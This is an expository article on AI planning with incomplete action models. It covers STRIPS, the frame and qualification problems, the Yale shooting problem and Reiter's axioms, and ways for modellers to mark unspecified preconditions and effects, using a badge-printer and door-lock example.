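# Acting on incomplete action models: marking what an action's description leaves unspecified

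## Action models, plans and what a model leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding, before acting, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planner uses an action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes, to simulate sequences of actions and search for one that reaches the goal. Traditionally, a human expert writes these descriptions, and experts leave out some of the conditions an action needs or the side effects it has. Most planners assume that an action has no conditions or effects beyond those described. *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002) instead proposes that the expert mark which parts of the model are complete, and that the agent prefer plans that rely less on the other parts.

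### States, actions and the next state

The usual notation comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), work at the research institute SRI that applied theorem proving to problem solving. In this style of planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and every fact outside the set is false. A literal is a fact or its negation, such as "power is on" or "power is not on".

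An action description consists of preconditions, the literals that must be true for the action to work, and effects, the literals that the action makes true. An effect is either an add effect, which makes a fact true, or a delete effect, which makes a fact false. The textbook example is picking up a block in the blocks world, a toy domain in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table. The hand must be empty, the block must be on the table, and nothing may be on top of the block. Afterwards the hand holds the block (an add effect), and all three of those facts have become false (delete effects).

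Write $Pre(a)$, $Add(a)$ and $Del(a)$ for the preconditions, add effects and delete effects of an action $a$. The state that follows when an agent tries $a$ in state $s$ is

$$next(s,a)=\begin{cases}(s\setminus Del(a))\cup Add(a) & \text{if every literal in } Pre(a) \text{ is true in } s\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If an action's preconditions all hold, applying it removes the facts listed as deleted, inserts those listed as added and leaves all others unchanged. If any precondition is false, nothing changes.

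A plan is a sequence of actions, and a planner computes its outcome by starting from the initial state and applying the rule once for each action. The goal is a set of literals that must be true at the end. The initial state specifies whether each fact is true or false, but the goal usually specifies only a few facts and allows the others to be either.

### A badge and a door

An agent has two actions. "Print badge" needs power and yields a badge. "Unlock door" has no listed precondition and yields an unlocked door. Power is on at the start, and the goal is to have a badge and an unlocked door. According to these descriptions, the agent can reach the goal by taking the actions in either order. Now suppose that the electric lock shares a circuit with the printer, and that unlocking the door also cuts the power, but the action's description omits this effect.

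| Order | According to the description | If unlocking also cuts the power |
|---|---|---|
| Print, then unlock | {power} → {power, badge} → {power, badge, unlocked} | {power} → {power, badge} → {badge, unlocked} |
| Unlock, then print | {power} → {power, unlocked} → {power, unlocked, badge} | {power} → {unlocked} → {unlocked} |

Printing first still works, because the badge exists before the power goes off. If the agent unlocks the door first, the precondition of "Print badge" is false, so that action changes nothing and the agent ends up at an open door without a badge. In planning terms, unlocking has clobbered the power, meaning that it made false a fact that a later step needed.

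The rule that a failed action changes nothing is a lenient convention. Ordinary STRIPS planning is stricter. It leaves the outcome of an action with a false precondition undefined, so any plan that contains one fails. The choice of rule makes no difference for the two plans above, but it matters when an agent adds a step as insurance. Suppose the agent prints a badge, unlocks, and prints again in case the lock swallowed the first badge. If unlocking cuts the power but leaves the badge alone, the second printing cannot run. The plan still succeeds under the lenient rule but fails under the strict one, even though the agent has everything it wanted. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) adopts the lenient rule because otherwise it could not describe adding actions as a way to make a plan safer.

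Still, the lenient rule that an action with a false precondition has no effect is not always true. Sending a job to a printer without power probably does nothing, but forcing a key into the wrong lock may break the key. *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002), a follow-up paper from the same year, softens the rule slightly by saying that such an action has no *anticipated* effect.

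### The given model and the true model

The example involves two models. The given model, $D$, is the set of action descriptions that the planner has. The true model, $D_{true}$, is the complete and correct set, which the planner lacks. Garland and Lesh assume that every domain has a true model and that $D$ contains a subset of its information, so each given description lists some, possibly all, of the action's real preconditions and effects.

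So the given model is correct but incomplete. Every listed precondition is necessary, and every listed effect follows when the action works, but the planner cannot assume that the lists include every precondition and effect. The description of "Unlock door" above is correct because unlocking does unlock the door, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the power.

This is a strong premise. It excludes the common error of an expert writing down something false, for instance that the door needs a badge when it opens without one. It also excludes effects that depend on circumstances, such as a lock that cuts the power only while the alarm is armed; Garland and Lesh left such conditional effects to later work. The premise implies that if a plan works under $D$ but fails in the world, the cause is something missing from $D$.

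Garland and Lesh define a test, $achieves(D, s_0, g, p)$, which is true when simulating plan $p$ from initial state $s_0$, assuming $D$ is correct and complete, ends in a state where goal $g$ holds. A planner can run this test on $D$, but it cannot run the test that matters to the agent, which uses $D_{true}$ instead. In the example, both orders pass the test on $D$, but only printing first passes it on $D_{true}$.

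It would be too quick to conclude that printing first is simply the right answer. The power cut is one guess about what the true model contains, and other guesses give other verdicts:

- If the lock keeps the badge, printing first fails and unlocking first succeeds.
- If the door needs a badge after all, unlocking first fails.
- If the printer needs paper and there is none, both orders fail.

Garland and Lesh discuss a two-action example with the same structure. They favour the order that corresponds to printing first because there are fewer ways an omission could make it fail. This is a reason to prefer that order, but it is far from a proof.

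Omissions can also hide solutions. If the power had been off at the start, the given model would have contained no successful plan, but one would exist if unlocking the door happened to switch the power on.

### Ignorance of the state, of chance and of the action itself

An agent can be in the dark about several different things, and planning research has treated them unequally.

The agent may not know the current state, such as whether the power is on. The standard answers are to include a step that senses the missing fact or to build a plan that works in every state compatible with what the agent knows. Both have drawbacks. Kambhampati's talk *Model-Lite Planning for Autonomy in the presence of Humans*, from Arizona State University, describes a rescue robot that must reach the end of a hallway and should, if it can, report wounded people in the rooms along the way, though it does not know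 where they are. The robot drives straight to the end if it assumes that nobody exists beyond those it has on record, but spends its time sensing if it insists on settling every unknown before it plans.

Incompleteness in a model is different from chance in the domain. If a printer jams one time in ten, nobody can predict whether it will jam on a given job, even with a perfect description of the printer. Planners for such domains work with actions that have several possible outcomes, often with a probability for each. Using these actions to handle incomplete models makes more work for the expert, who must list all the outcomes that an action might have. Garland and Lesh make this complaint about planning with non-deterministic actions, and Kambhampati makes a similar one about stochastic models, which require known probabilities.

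Another kind of uncertainty, and the subject of this report, is ignorance of the action descriptions. For example, unlocking the door either always cuts the power or never does, and the agent does not know which. Nguyen and colleagues point out that trying again therefore helps against bad luck but not against a wrong belief about how an action works. In *Towards Model-lite Planning*, Yoon and Kambhampati (2007) attach a weight to each precondition and effect, and a weight below one can mean either that the effect is random or that the modeller is unsure of it. They accept that their notation cannot distinguish these cases, because they think an agent without full knowledge should look for the plan most likely to succeed in either case. That seems reasonable for a plan that uses each doubtful action once, but it fails when a plan repeats an action in the hope of better luck.

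Incomplete knowledge of actions can also make an agent uncertain about the state. In their first paper, Garland and Lesh give the planner a complete initial state, but they note that uncertainty about the state arises as soon as the agent acts. After unlocking the door, an agent that does not fully know what unlocking does can no longer be sure that the power is on.

### Why complete descriptions are rare

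The most common reason given for leaving action models incomplete is the effort of writing them. Garland and Lesh call writing complete descriptions "exceedingly difficult and time-consuming". They believe, but do not measure, that the difficulty of obtaining models is the main obstacle to using planners in practice. Yoon and Kambhampati similarly name web services and automated computing as areas where planning could be useful but people do not use it much, partly because somebody would first have to write the domain definition.

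Action models also leave things out because people forget them or never knew them. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* attributes the difficulty of writing complete descriptions to human error and lack of domain knowledge. Yoon and Kambhampati argue that experts often have plenty of background knowledge but find it hard to write a set of actions that respects all of it. For example, stating that a block has at most one other block on top of it is much easier than writing every action so that no sequence of them breaks this rule. Similarly, the building manager in the badge example may know that the lock and the printer share a circuit, but she thinks of this as a fact about the wiring and doesn't recall it when someone asks her what unlocking a door does.

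In some domains, no expert can guarantee that an action's description is complete. Garland and Lesh's second paper, written for a NASA workshop on planning for space, gives the example of driving on the surface of another planet, which no human expert has experienced directly. Nguyen and colleagues, however, cite NASA mission planning and factory floors as settings where detailed models are both necessary and feasible. The two statements probably concern different parts of a mission. Engineers can describe the commands of a spacecraft they built, but they can't predict from that how a wheel will behave in soil nobody has touched.

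In his talk, Kambhampati rejects, as a general policy, delaying planning until the expert or machine learning has completed the model, since the model may never become complete and the agent has to act in the meantime. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* also mentions two difficulties with learning: data may be scarce, and many features of a domain are irrelevant to the goals.

### Model-lite planning

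Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, turned these complaints into a research programme. Planning research had concentrated on finding plans efficiently, given a complete model. In his talk, Kambhampati recalls that planners once needed minutes for plans of six to ten actions and had come to produce plans of a hundred actions in seconds. The field was now moving towards even richer models. He objected that in many domains the first bottleneck is getting a model "at any level of completeness", and that a faster planner is no use where nobody can supply one. He called for "model-lite" planning, which reduces what the expert has to write but may also reduce what the planner can do.

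With a complete action model, a planner can infer from the action descriptions alone whether a plan will work. That certainty is lost when the model is incomplete, because a plan can follow from the descriptions and still fail. The planner then needs another standard for judging plans. *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning* (2012) judges a plan by its chance of success under the complete model, which the planner does not have.

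*Model-Lite Case-Based Planning* argues that a planner can produce good plans only if it has some source of knowledge besides the incomplete model, and it uses a library of plans that worked in the past. Garland and Lesh make the stronger claim that an agent can improve its odds even when the expert has said nothing about where the gaps are, by counting the places where an omission could hurt each plan. The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Counting can show that one plan is more likely to work than another, provided that omissions are spread fairly evenly across the model, but it cannot show that either plan is likely to work.

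Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati observe in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* that people who cannot guarantee a complete model can often say which parts may be incomplete. The building manager, for example, might not know whether the lock affects the power, but she may well know that printing a badge has no effect on the door.

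## The frame problem and the assumption that unlisted effects do not exist

The building manager knows that printing a badge does nothing to the door and would hardly bother to mention it, but in formal logic it has to be stated. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, met this problem while designing a program that would prove, from sentences about the world, that a course of action reaches a goal. In their test case, one person looks up another's telephone number and dials it, and the program should be able to prove that the two are then in conversation. The proof failed because nothing in the axioms implied that the caller still has a telephone after opening the phone book, or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes added both facts by hand, admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc", and named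 the difficulty the frame problem.

### Counting the axioms

McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, later defined the frame problem as how to avoid stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. The problem arises because a deduction yields only what is true in every world that fits the axioms. Suppose the only axiom about unlocking is that the door is unlocked afterwards. Worlds in which the power also goes off or the badge vanishes fit that axiom, so nobody can deduce that the agent still has power or a badge. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of John, who wakes up and eats breakfast. Without a further axiom, it does not follow that he is still awake.

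The missing sentences are frame axioms, each of which states that a particular action leaves a particular fact alone. The badge example has two actions and three facts, and it needs four of them:

| | Power | Badge | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print badge | frame axiom | effect | frame axiom |
| Unlock door | frame axiom | frame axiom | effect |

McCarthy and Hayes calculated that $n$ actions and $m$ facts may require as many as $mn$ frame axioms, each stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. A model of a building with 50 actions and 200 facts has 10,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes three facts, the modeller writes 150 effects and 9,850 frame axioms. Nearly all of these axioms are uninteresting, and a few are probably wrong. Hanks and McDermott remark that even the axiom that a person stays awake through breakfast will occasionally be false.

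### The STRIPS convention

McCarthy and Hayes themselves sketched a solution. The modeller describes an action by the facts it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged", much as an assignment in a programming language changes only one variable. STRIPS works this way. Its next-state rule keeps every unlisted fact as it was, so a single line of code replaces all 9,850 axioms. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy, because the program leaves each fact alone until an action's list changes it. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, suggest that the inefficiency of general theorem proving led many researchers to abandon the logical approach for STRIPS.

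According to Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, STRIPS often cannot express domains with constraints between facts, simultaneous actions or observations made at different times. A less obvious drawback is that STRIPS leaves assumptions about what an action doesn't change unstated. Somebody can doubt, test and withdraw a frame axiom stating that unlocking leaves the power on. A STRIPS model contains no such sentence, but its update rule still keeps the power on in the state the planner predicts.

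### Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

John McCarthy wanted to keep the logic but let it jump to conclusions. His technique, circumscription, reads a set of axioms so that some chosen property applies to as few things as the axioms permit. For the frame problem the property is abnormality. Write $T(f,s)$ for "fact $f$ is true in situation $s$" and $AB(f,e,s)$ for "$f$ is abnormal with respect to event $e$ in $s$". A single axiom then covers persistence:

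$$T(f,s)\wedge\neg AB(f,e,s)\rightarrow T(f,result(e,s))$$

A fact that is true before an event stays true after it unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. The modeller lists the known abnormalities, for example that being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. Circumscription then discards every possible history that has all the abnormalities of another history plus at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the remaining histories, which logicians call minimal models.

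Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tried this on a very small story. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun makes the person dead, which is abnormal with respect to staying alive. The axioms list no effect of waiting. Two histories survive:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
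|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | shooting ends the life |
| Unwanted | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | waiting unloads the gun |

No history has zero abnormalities, because if the person stayed alive and the gun stayed loaded through the wait, the shot would produce one. Each of these histories has exactly one, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription allows both. It therefore implies only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story. Hanks and McDermott got the same result from two other logics designed for drawing tentative conclusions, one of them McDermott's own.

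The unwanted history appears when one reasons backwards. If the shot was normal and the person survived it, the gun cannot have been loaded, so something must have unloaded it, and the wait is the only candidate. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which rules out the unloading because it happens before the shot. Vladimir Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that could express such an order. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied, because the preference for late changes now determined the conclusion and the logic only recorded it. McCarthy (1986) conceded in notes from January of that year that circumscription with the current abnormality theories sometimes failed to do what he wanted, and he did not yet know whether the circumscription or the theories needed changing.

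In the unwanted history, the gun comes unloaded during the wait, an effect that the description of waiting does not list. Everyone rejects this history because waiting was meant to do nothing. But an agent with an incomplete action model that loads, waits, shoots and finds its target alive has good reason to reason backwards and wonder whether the gun came unloaded. Vo and Foo raise this against a later solution by Hudson Turner, which avoids the Yale problem by blocking backward reasoning. They do not see how it would handle a surprise, such as a gun that turns out to be empty after a wait.

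### Reiter's solution: from "if" to "if and only if"

Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution needs no minimising and, according to Vo and Foo, combines two earlier ideas. Edwin Pednault generated frame axioms from effect axioms, assuming that the effect axioms contain every causal law connecting the action with the fact. Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert instead listed everything that could explain a change. In an example from Schubert's *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (1994), a wall changes colour only if somebody paints or wallpapers it, so if nobody has done either, its colour has not changed.

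The badge shows how the pieces fit together. Write $do(a,s)$ for the situation after action $a$ in situation $s$. The description of "Print badge" gives an effect axiom:

$$a=print\wedge Power(s)\rightarrow Badge(do(a,s))$$

Two closure axioms follow, one for gaining a badge and one for losing it. Printing is the only listed way to gain a badge, and there is no listed way to lose one:

$$\neg Badge(s)\wedge Badge(do(a,s))\rightarrow a=print\wedge Power(s)$$

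$$Badge(s)\rightarrow Badge(do(a,s))$$

Together, the three are equivalent to one successor state axiom:

$$Badge(do(a,s))\leftrightarrow (a=print\wedge Power(s))\vee Badge(s)$$

The agent has a badge after an action if and only if it already had one or the action was printing one with the power on. Reiter keeps preconditions in separate axioms, but including the power condition in this one matches the lenient rule for failed actions. The modeller now needs one axiom per fact, so the building with 50 actions needs 200 axioms instead of 9,850. A program can generate them from the effects.

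The completeness assumption enters with the closure axioms. The description supports the effect axiom, but it supports the closure axioms only if it leaves nothing out. If the lock swallows badges, the last of them is false. The fact that matters most in the example, the power, makes this starker. No description mentions any effect on power, so the same procedure gives

$$Power(do(a,s))\leftrightarrow Power(s)$$

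which means that nothing the agent can do will ever switch the power on or off. Nobody wrote this or anything like it. The whole axiom comes from silence. If unlocking does cut the power, the correct axiom is

$$Power(do(a,s))\leftrightarrow Power(s)\wedge a\neq unlock$$

De Giacomo and Levesque say Reiter's solution rests on a "strong completeness assumption", and they give ordinary cases in which it fails. A robot can conclude that a door it opened is still open if it is alone in the building, but not if there are other occupants. The robot may also know that a warning light stays on until the robot turns it off, yet be unable to predict when the light will come on. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) calls the assumption metatheoretic. It is about the axioms and is not one of them, so an agent reasoning with the axioms cannot question it.

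### Unlisted preconditions and indirect effects

The effect axiom for printing also assumes that a printer needs only power. McCarthy and Hayes noticed the same kind of problem in their telephone example. Somebody may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, the telephone company may have got the entry wrong, or the whole system may be out of order. A modeller can add a condition to exclude each of these, but can always think of more. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem. The usual example is that drivers make sure they have the key before starting a car, but hardly anyone checks the tailpipe for an obstruction.

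Vo and Foo argue that the qualification problem is harder than the frame problem in one respect. The agent has to expect an action to succeed and then drop that expectation when it learns of an obstruction, so it needs a logic in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Reiter's axioms are written in ordinary logic, where new information cannot do this. In Vo and Foo's view, every solution in ordinary logic assumes that actions always succeed.

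They also point out that an unlisted condition may prevent only some of an action's effects. For example, a person in a bulletproof jacket survives the shot, but the gun still makes a noise and uses up its cartridge. The plain action models described so far cannot represent this, because each action has a single list of preconditions and either all of its effects follow or none do.

The ramification problem concerns effects that an action has only through some other regularity in the world. Suppose the manager records the wiring as a general rule that the printer never has power while the door is unlocked. If the agent now unlocks the door with the power on, the STRIPS rule returns a state in which the door is unlocked and the power is still on, which violates the manager's rule. Unlocking the door may cut the power, which would be an indirect effect, or the lock may be unable to open while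 the power is on, which would be an extra precondition. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, observes that constraints between facts can imply both indirect effects and extra preconditions. Vo and Foo note that the way a constraint is written does not distinguish the two cases, so the manager has to know which she meant.

### Two managers, one description

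Suppose two managers each describe the action "Unlock door" as having no preconditions and one effect. One has traced the cables and knows that the lock cannot affect the printer, while the other has never thought about the wiring. Any method that works from the description alone has to treat the two cases alike, and a planner using STRIPS or Reiter's axioms concludes in both that the power stays on. With the second manager's description, that conclusion is only a guess.

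All the answers above share this limit. They derive persistence from a complete list of effects, some of them very well, but work on the logic cannot establish that the list is complete. That depends on facts about the domain, such as its locks and cables. Vo and Foo use the term "domain omniscience" for the assumption that a fact changes only if the reasoner knows of an action that might change it. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* concedes that there is no uniform way to decide which facts an agent can affect.

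The tedious list of frame axioms that McCarthy and Hayes wanted to avoid would have distinguished the two managers' descriptions. The first manager could have written "unlocking leaves the power as it was", and the second could have omitted that line. Turning frame axioms into a default saved thousands of lines, but it also meant that a writer could no longer leave an effect unspecified by omitting its axiom.

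Schubert keeps some of that option. He writes his closure axioms by hand, separately from the effects, because he expects Reiter's assumption to fail in realistic domains. His example is a robot that goes to an object. The robot ends up next to that object, but it may also end up next to other things nearby, depending on its path. So a modeller cannot say exactly when the robot ends up next to a given thing, but she can say that this happens only if the robot goes to that thing or to something near it. This rules out most of the possible changes and leaves a few open. Other logics let her exempt chosen facts from persistence.

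Causal diagrams make the same assumption. In the diagrams that Judea Pearl developed, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly influence the second. A missing arrow means that it does not. A diagram of the badge example has arrows from printing and from power to the badge, and from unlocking to the door. Omitting an arrow from unlocking to power is a stronger claim than drawing any of these arrows, because an arrow leaves the size of the influence open and a missing arrow sets it to zero. A modeller who is unsure whether an influence exists can still draw an arrow for it, whereas an action description treats every listed effect as certain and every unlisted one as impossible. But she can only do this for influences she has thought of, and the manager who traced the cables would still draw the same diagram as the one who never considered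 them. Unlocking the door and watching the printer could reveal a wrongly omitted arrow, but the diagram does not record whether anyone has run that experiment.

### The assumption as an approximation

Nearly every planner still assumes that unlisted effects do not exist. The assumption takes no extra writing, and it is right about most pairs of actions and facts, because most actions leave most facts alone. Schubert defends the related assumption that one knows every action that has taken place. He thinks this requires only "practical certainty", not omniscience. Somebody in a room usually knows what has happened there, and somebody who plans to repaint a wall also plans to keep others from meddling with it. He takes a similar view of effects. If the wall he painted blue dries green, he will revise his axiom, but until then he may well be best off reasoning with it.

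Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, offers a way to measure how far one can rely on such axioms. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the idea of judging logical rules by this standard comes from Leslie Valiant. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over situations, where each situation $x$ settles whether each fact is true or false. A rule $R$ is $(1-\epsilon)$-valid if

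$$\Pr_{x\in D}[R(x)=1]\geq 1-\epsilon$$

that is, if it is false in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. Juba gives frame axioms as an example of rules that are not strictly true in the real world but are useful as approximations.

Ordinary deduction still works with rules of this kind. If a conclusion follows from rules with errors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_k$, its error is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_k$. So if the proof that a plan works relies on thirty frame axioms, each 99.9% valid, and everything else in the proof is certain, the conclusion is at least 97% valid. If each axiom is only 99% valid, the guarantee drops to 70%, and with a hundred such axioms there is no guarantee. Juba proves that no better bound is possible without knowing more about $D$, because the rules may fail on different occasions, in which case their errors add up. Long plans that rely on many facts staying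 unchanged therefore need axioms with very small errors.

The more serious problem is that an axiom can be true of almost every action and still be wrong whenever its condition is met. "If the power is on and somebody unlocks the door, the power stays on" is an implication, and an implication counts as true whenever its condition is false. Suppose that one in a thousand of the actions people take in the building is unlocking this door, and that it cuts the power every time. Over all those actions, the axiom is at least 99.9% valid. But that figure applies to actions drawn at random, and an agent that chooses to unlock the door while the power is on will get a wrong prediction from the axiom every time.

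Planners make such choices constantly, and they probably favor some actions over others. An action whose description omits a real precondition looks easier than it is, so a planner searching for the shortest plan is somewhat more likely to pick it. If the omission concerns a fixed feature of the world, as it does with the wiring, the plan will fail on every attempt, whatever the average over all actions. The measure also ignores how serious a failure is, so a missing badge and a wrecked rover each count as one false case.

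Finally, someone has to find the value of $\epsilon$. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes objected to attaching probabilities to every statement, partly because the information needed to assign them is not ordinarily available. Juba addresses this by judging rules from examples, including ones in which some facts are hidden. That works for a door that people use every day, but there may be no examples of the action for a rover on another planet, the case Garland and Lesh had in mind.

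## Ways of stating where an action description is incomplete

A planner can treat the two managers' descriptions of "Unlock door" differently only if the managers write something more. Garland and Lesh use a convention in which a manager lists what she knows the action does not need or change, and the planner treats everything else as possible. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* and Nguyen and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which she lists what the action might need or change, and the planner treats everything else as impossible.

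### Completeness statements

Garland and Lesh took their idea from research on agents that know only part of the state. The STRIPS rule that any fact not listed in the state is false works badly for a software agent that has looked at only some of the files on a computer, because the agent would assume that the files it hasn't seen don't exist. Without the rule, however, the agent could never conclude that a file is absent, even from a directory it has searched completely. A locally closed-world (LCW) statement applies the rule to only one part of the state. For example, given an LCW statement that it knows every file in a particular directory, the agent can conclude that a file is missing from that directory, but not from any other. Garland and Lesh cite Golden's PUCCINI (1998) and Babaian and Schmolze's PSIPlan (2000) as planners that use such statements.

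In Garland and Lesh's version, an action's preconditions and effects take the place of the files. They define three completeness statements about an action $a$ in the true model:

- $DoesNotRelyOn(a,x)$: neither the fact $x$ nor its negation is a precondition of $a$.
- $DoesNotMakeTrue(a,x)$: the literal $x$ is not an effect of $a$.
- $DoesNotMakeFalse(a,x)$: the negation of $x$ is not an effect of $a$.

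Two shorthands cover a whole action at once. Writing $Eff(a)$ for the listed effects, $CompletePreconditions(a)$ stands for

$$\forall x\,\big(x\notin Pre(a)\rightarrow DoesNotRelyOn(a,x)\big)$$

and $CompleteEffects(a)$ stands for

$$\forall x\,\big(x\notin Eff(a)\rightarrow DoesNotMakeTrue(a,x)\wedge DoesNotMakeFalse(a,x)\big)$$

With both formulas, a modeller assumes that one action's description is complete, as an ordinary planner assumes for every action. The formulas need care with negated literals. If an action lists "power is not on" as an effect, then "power is on" is missing from the list, and the second formula, read literally, implies that the action doesn't make "power is on" false. The intended meaning is presumably that the action changes only the facts its list mentions, whether positively or negated.

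The modeller supplies these statements, and Garland and Lesh's program draws no inferences from them. By definition, $DoesNotMakeFalse(unlock, power)$ and $DoesNotMakeTrue(unlock, \neg power)$ mean the same thing. But the program's procedure for finding a plan's hidden assumptions looks up only the first form, so a manager who wrote the second would still get a warning about the power.

### Possible preconditions and effects

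*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* calls its notation incomplete STRIPS. Each action has the known sets $Pre(a)$, $Add(a)$ and $Del(a)$, plus $\widetilde{Pre}(a)$, $\widetilde{Add}(a)$ and $\widetilde{Del}(a)$ for its possible preconditions, possible add effects and possible delete effects. Everything else, including the initial state and the goal, is as in ordinary STRIPS.

Each entry in the new sets is an incompleteness annotation. Deciding whether each annotation is real gives a completion, an ordinary STRIPS model. A model with $K$ annotations therefore has $2^K$ completions, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that the true model is one of them.

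In one example, a robot uses a gripper to carry balls between rooms. The modeller suspects that an internal fault prevents the gripper from lifting heavy balls, but nobody can confirm this until the robot tries. She therefore lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball. She is also unsure whether anyone has cleaned the gripper, so she lists "the ball is dirty" as a possible add effect. Each of the two annotations may or may not hold, so the description has four possible completions.

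Nguyen and colleagues also let the modeller attach a weight to each annotation, her estimate of how likely the precondition or effect is to be real. The weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, because preconditions and effects that are certain belong in the known sets and impossible ones are left out. If she gives no weight, the planner uses one half. A planner can use the weights to compute the probability that a plan succeeds.

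### One lock in both notations

Suppose a manager knows that the lock opens even during a power cut, but does not know whether it requires a badge, keeps the badge or cuts the power. For "Unlock door", her knowledge looks like this:

| | Known | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | none | badge | power, unlocked |
| Add effects | unlocked | none | power, badge |
| Delete effects | none | power, badge | unlocked |

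Each row contains all three facts exactly once. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* points out that known, possible and impossible features together cover all the facts, so any two columns determine the third.

Under Garland and Lesh's convention, the manager writes the known and impossible columns. This takes four completeness statements:

- $DoesNotRelyOn(unlock, power)$
- $DoesNotRelyOn(unlock, unlocked)$
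- $DoesNotMakeTrue(unlock, power)$
- $DoesNotMakeTrue(unlock, badge)$

She doesn't need to state that unlocking does not make "unlocked" false, because the listed effect already implies it. If she also knows everything about printing, she adds $CompletePreconditions(print)$ and $CompleteEffects(print)$, bringing the total to six statements.

Under the other convention, she writes the known and possible columns. This takes three annotations for unlocking and none for printing. Unlocking gets one possible precondition, "badge", and two possible delete effects, "power" and "badge".

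*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* prefers annotations when actions have few possible features, as they then take less writing. Its own example has four facts and three actions, so there are 36 places where a fact could be a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect. Seven of these are known, five are possible and the other 24 are impossible. The modeller therefore writes five annotations, while Garland and Lesh's convention would need up to 24 statements. The shorthands reduce this number, because one action has complete preconditions and another has complete effects, but it stays well above five.

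Nguyen and colleagues note that their annotations can also express the opposite convention. To do this, the modeller or a program lists as possible every feature that the modeller has neither included nor ruled out. Conversely, a program can write a completeness statement for every feature without an annotation.

The default weight works poorly after this translation. In the building with 200 facts, an action might change three of them while the modeller says nothing about the other 197. If all 197 become possible delete effects with weight one half, the action deletes about 98 of them in an average completion. Few real actions do this, so a modeller who wants to leave so much open needs much smaller weights.

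An annotation can also only name a fact that is already in the model. The printer in the badge example may need paper, but the model has no fact about paper, so nobody can list paper as a possible precondition without first adding one. Under Garland and Lesh's convention, the manager only has to leave out $CompletePreconditions(print)$. Their program then warns that printing might have an unlisted precondition, without having to identify it.

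### What a forgotten mark costs

The choice of convention matters most when the modeller overlooks something. Garland and Lesh's convention correctly gives the two managers different models. The manager who traced the cables writes $DoesNotMakeFalse(unlock, power)$, so the planner rules out a power cut. The manager who has never thought about the wiring writes nothing, so the planner treats a power cut as possible.

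Annotations can show where a modeller has doubts, but a missing annotation doesn't show whether she knew the answer or never considered the question. For example, one manager may write no annotation because she knows that unlocking leaves the power on, and another because she has never thought about whether it does. The planner receives the same model from both and assumes in each case that the power stays on.

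Forgetting a completeness statement only makes the planner more cautious than necessary. If the lock is harmless and the first manager forgets to say so, the planner may needlessly print first or add a step, and with enough such omissions it may decide not to act. A forgotten annotation instead leaves a hidden assumption, which may lead the planner to choose a plan that fails.

The reverse is true of mistakes in what the modeller does write. An unnecessary annotation makes the planner too careful, whereas a false completeness statement hides a real danger. $CompleteEffects(unlock)$ is especially risky because, in a building with 200 facts, it is a claim about nearly all of them. A modeller who is tired of warnings might write it for every action, along with $CompletePreconditions$, and would then be back to an ordinary STRIPS model.

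A planner that treats everything unlisted as possible also has less information to work with. Without any completeness statements, it can only count the ways an omission could hurt each plan, while a planner using a model without annotations has no reason to prefer one working plan to another. But a few well-chosen annotations identify the doubtful places and keep the number of completions manageable. The building with 50 actions and 200 facts has 30,000 places for a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect, and leaving most of them open would make the number of completions thousands of digits long.

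Garland and Lesh's convention therefore seems safer for actions that nobody has reviewed, since an expert cannot annotate a gap she doesn't know about. Annotations are more convenient once someone has reviewed each action and few doubts remain.

### Occlusion, release and non-inertial facts

Logics of action already had ways to leave an effect open, which they needed for actions such as tossing a coin. One of them is occlusion, from Erik Sandewall's book *Features and Fluents*. Doherty and Kvarnström (2008), in *Temporal Action Logics*, describe the family of logics that grew out of it. To occlude a fact at some moment is to permit it to change at that moment. Write $Occlude(t,f)$ for "fact $f$ is occluded at time $t$" and $Holds(t,f)$ for "$f$ is true at time $t$". Persistence then takes the compact form that Magnusson and Doherty give:

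$$\neg Occlude(t+1,f)\rightarrow \big(Holds(t,f)\leftrightarrow Holds(t+1,f)\big)$$

A fact that is not occluded keeps its value. Whether an occluded fact changes depends on the other statements in the theory.

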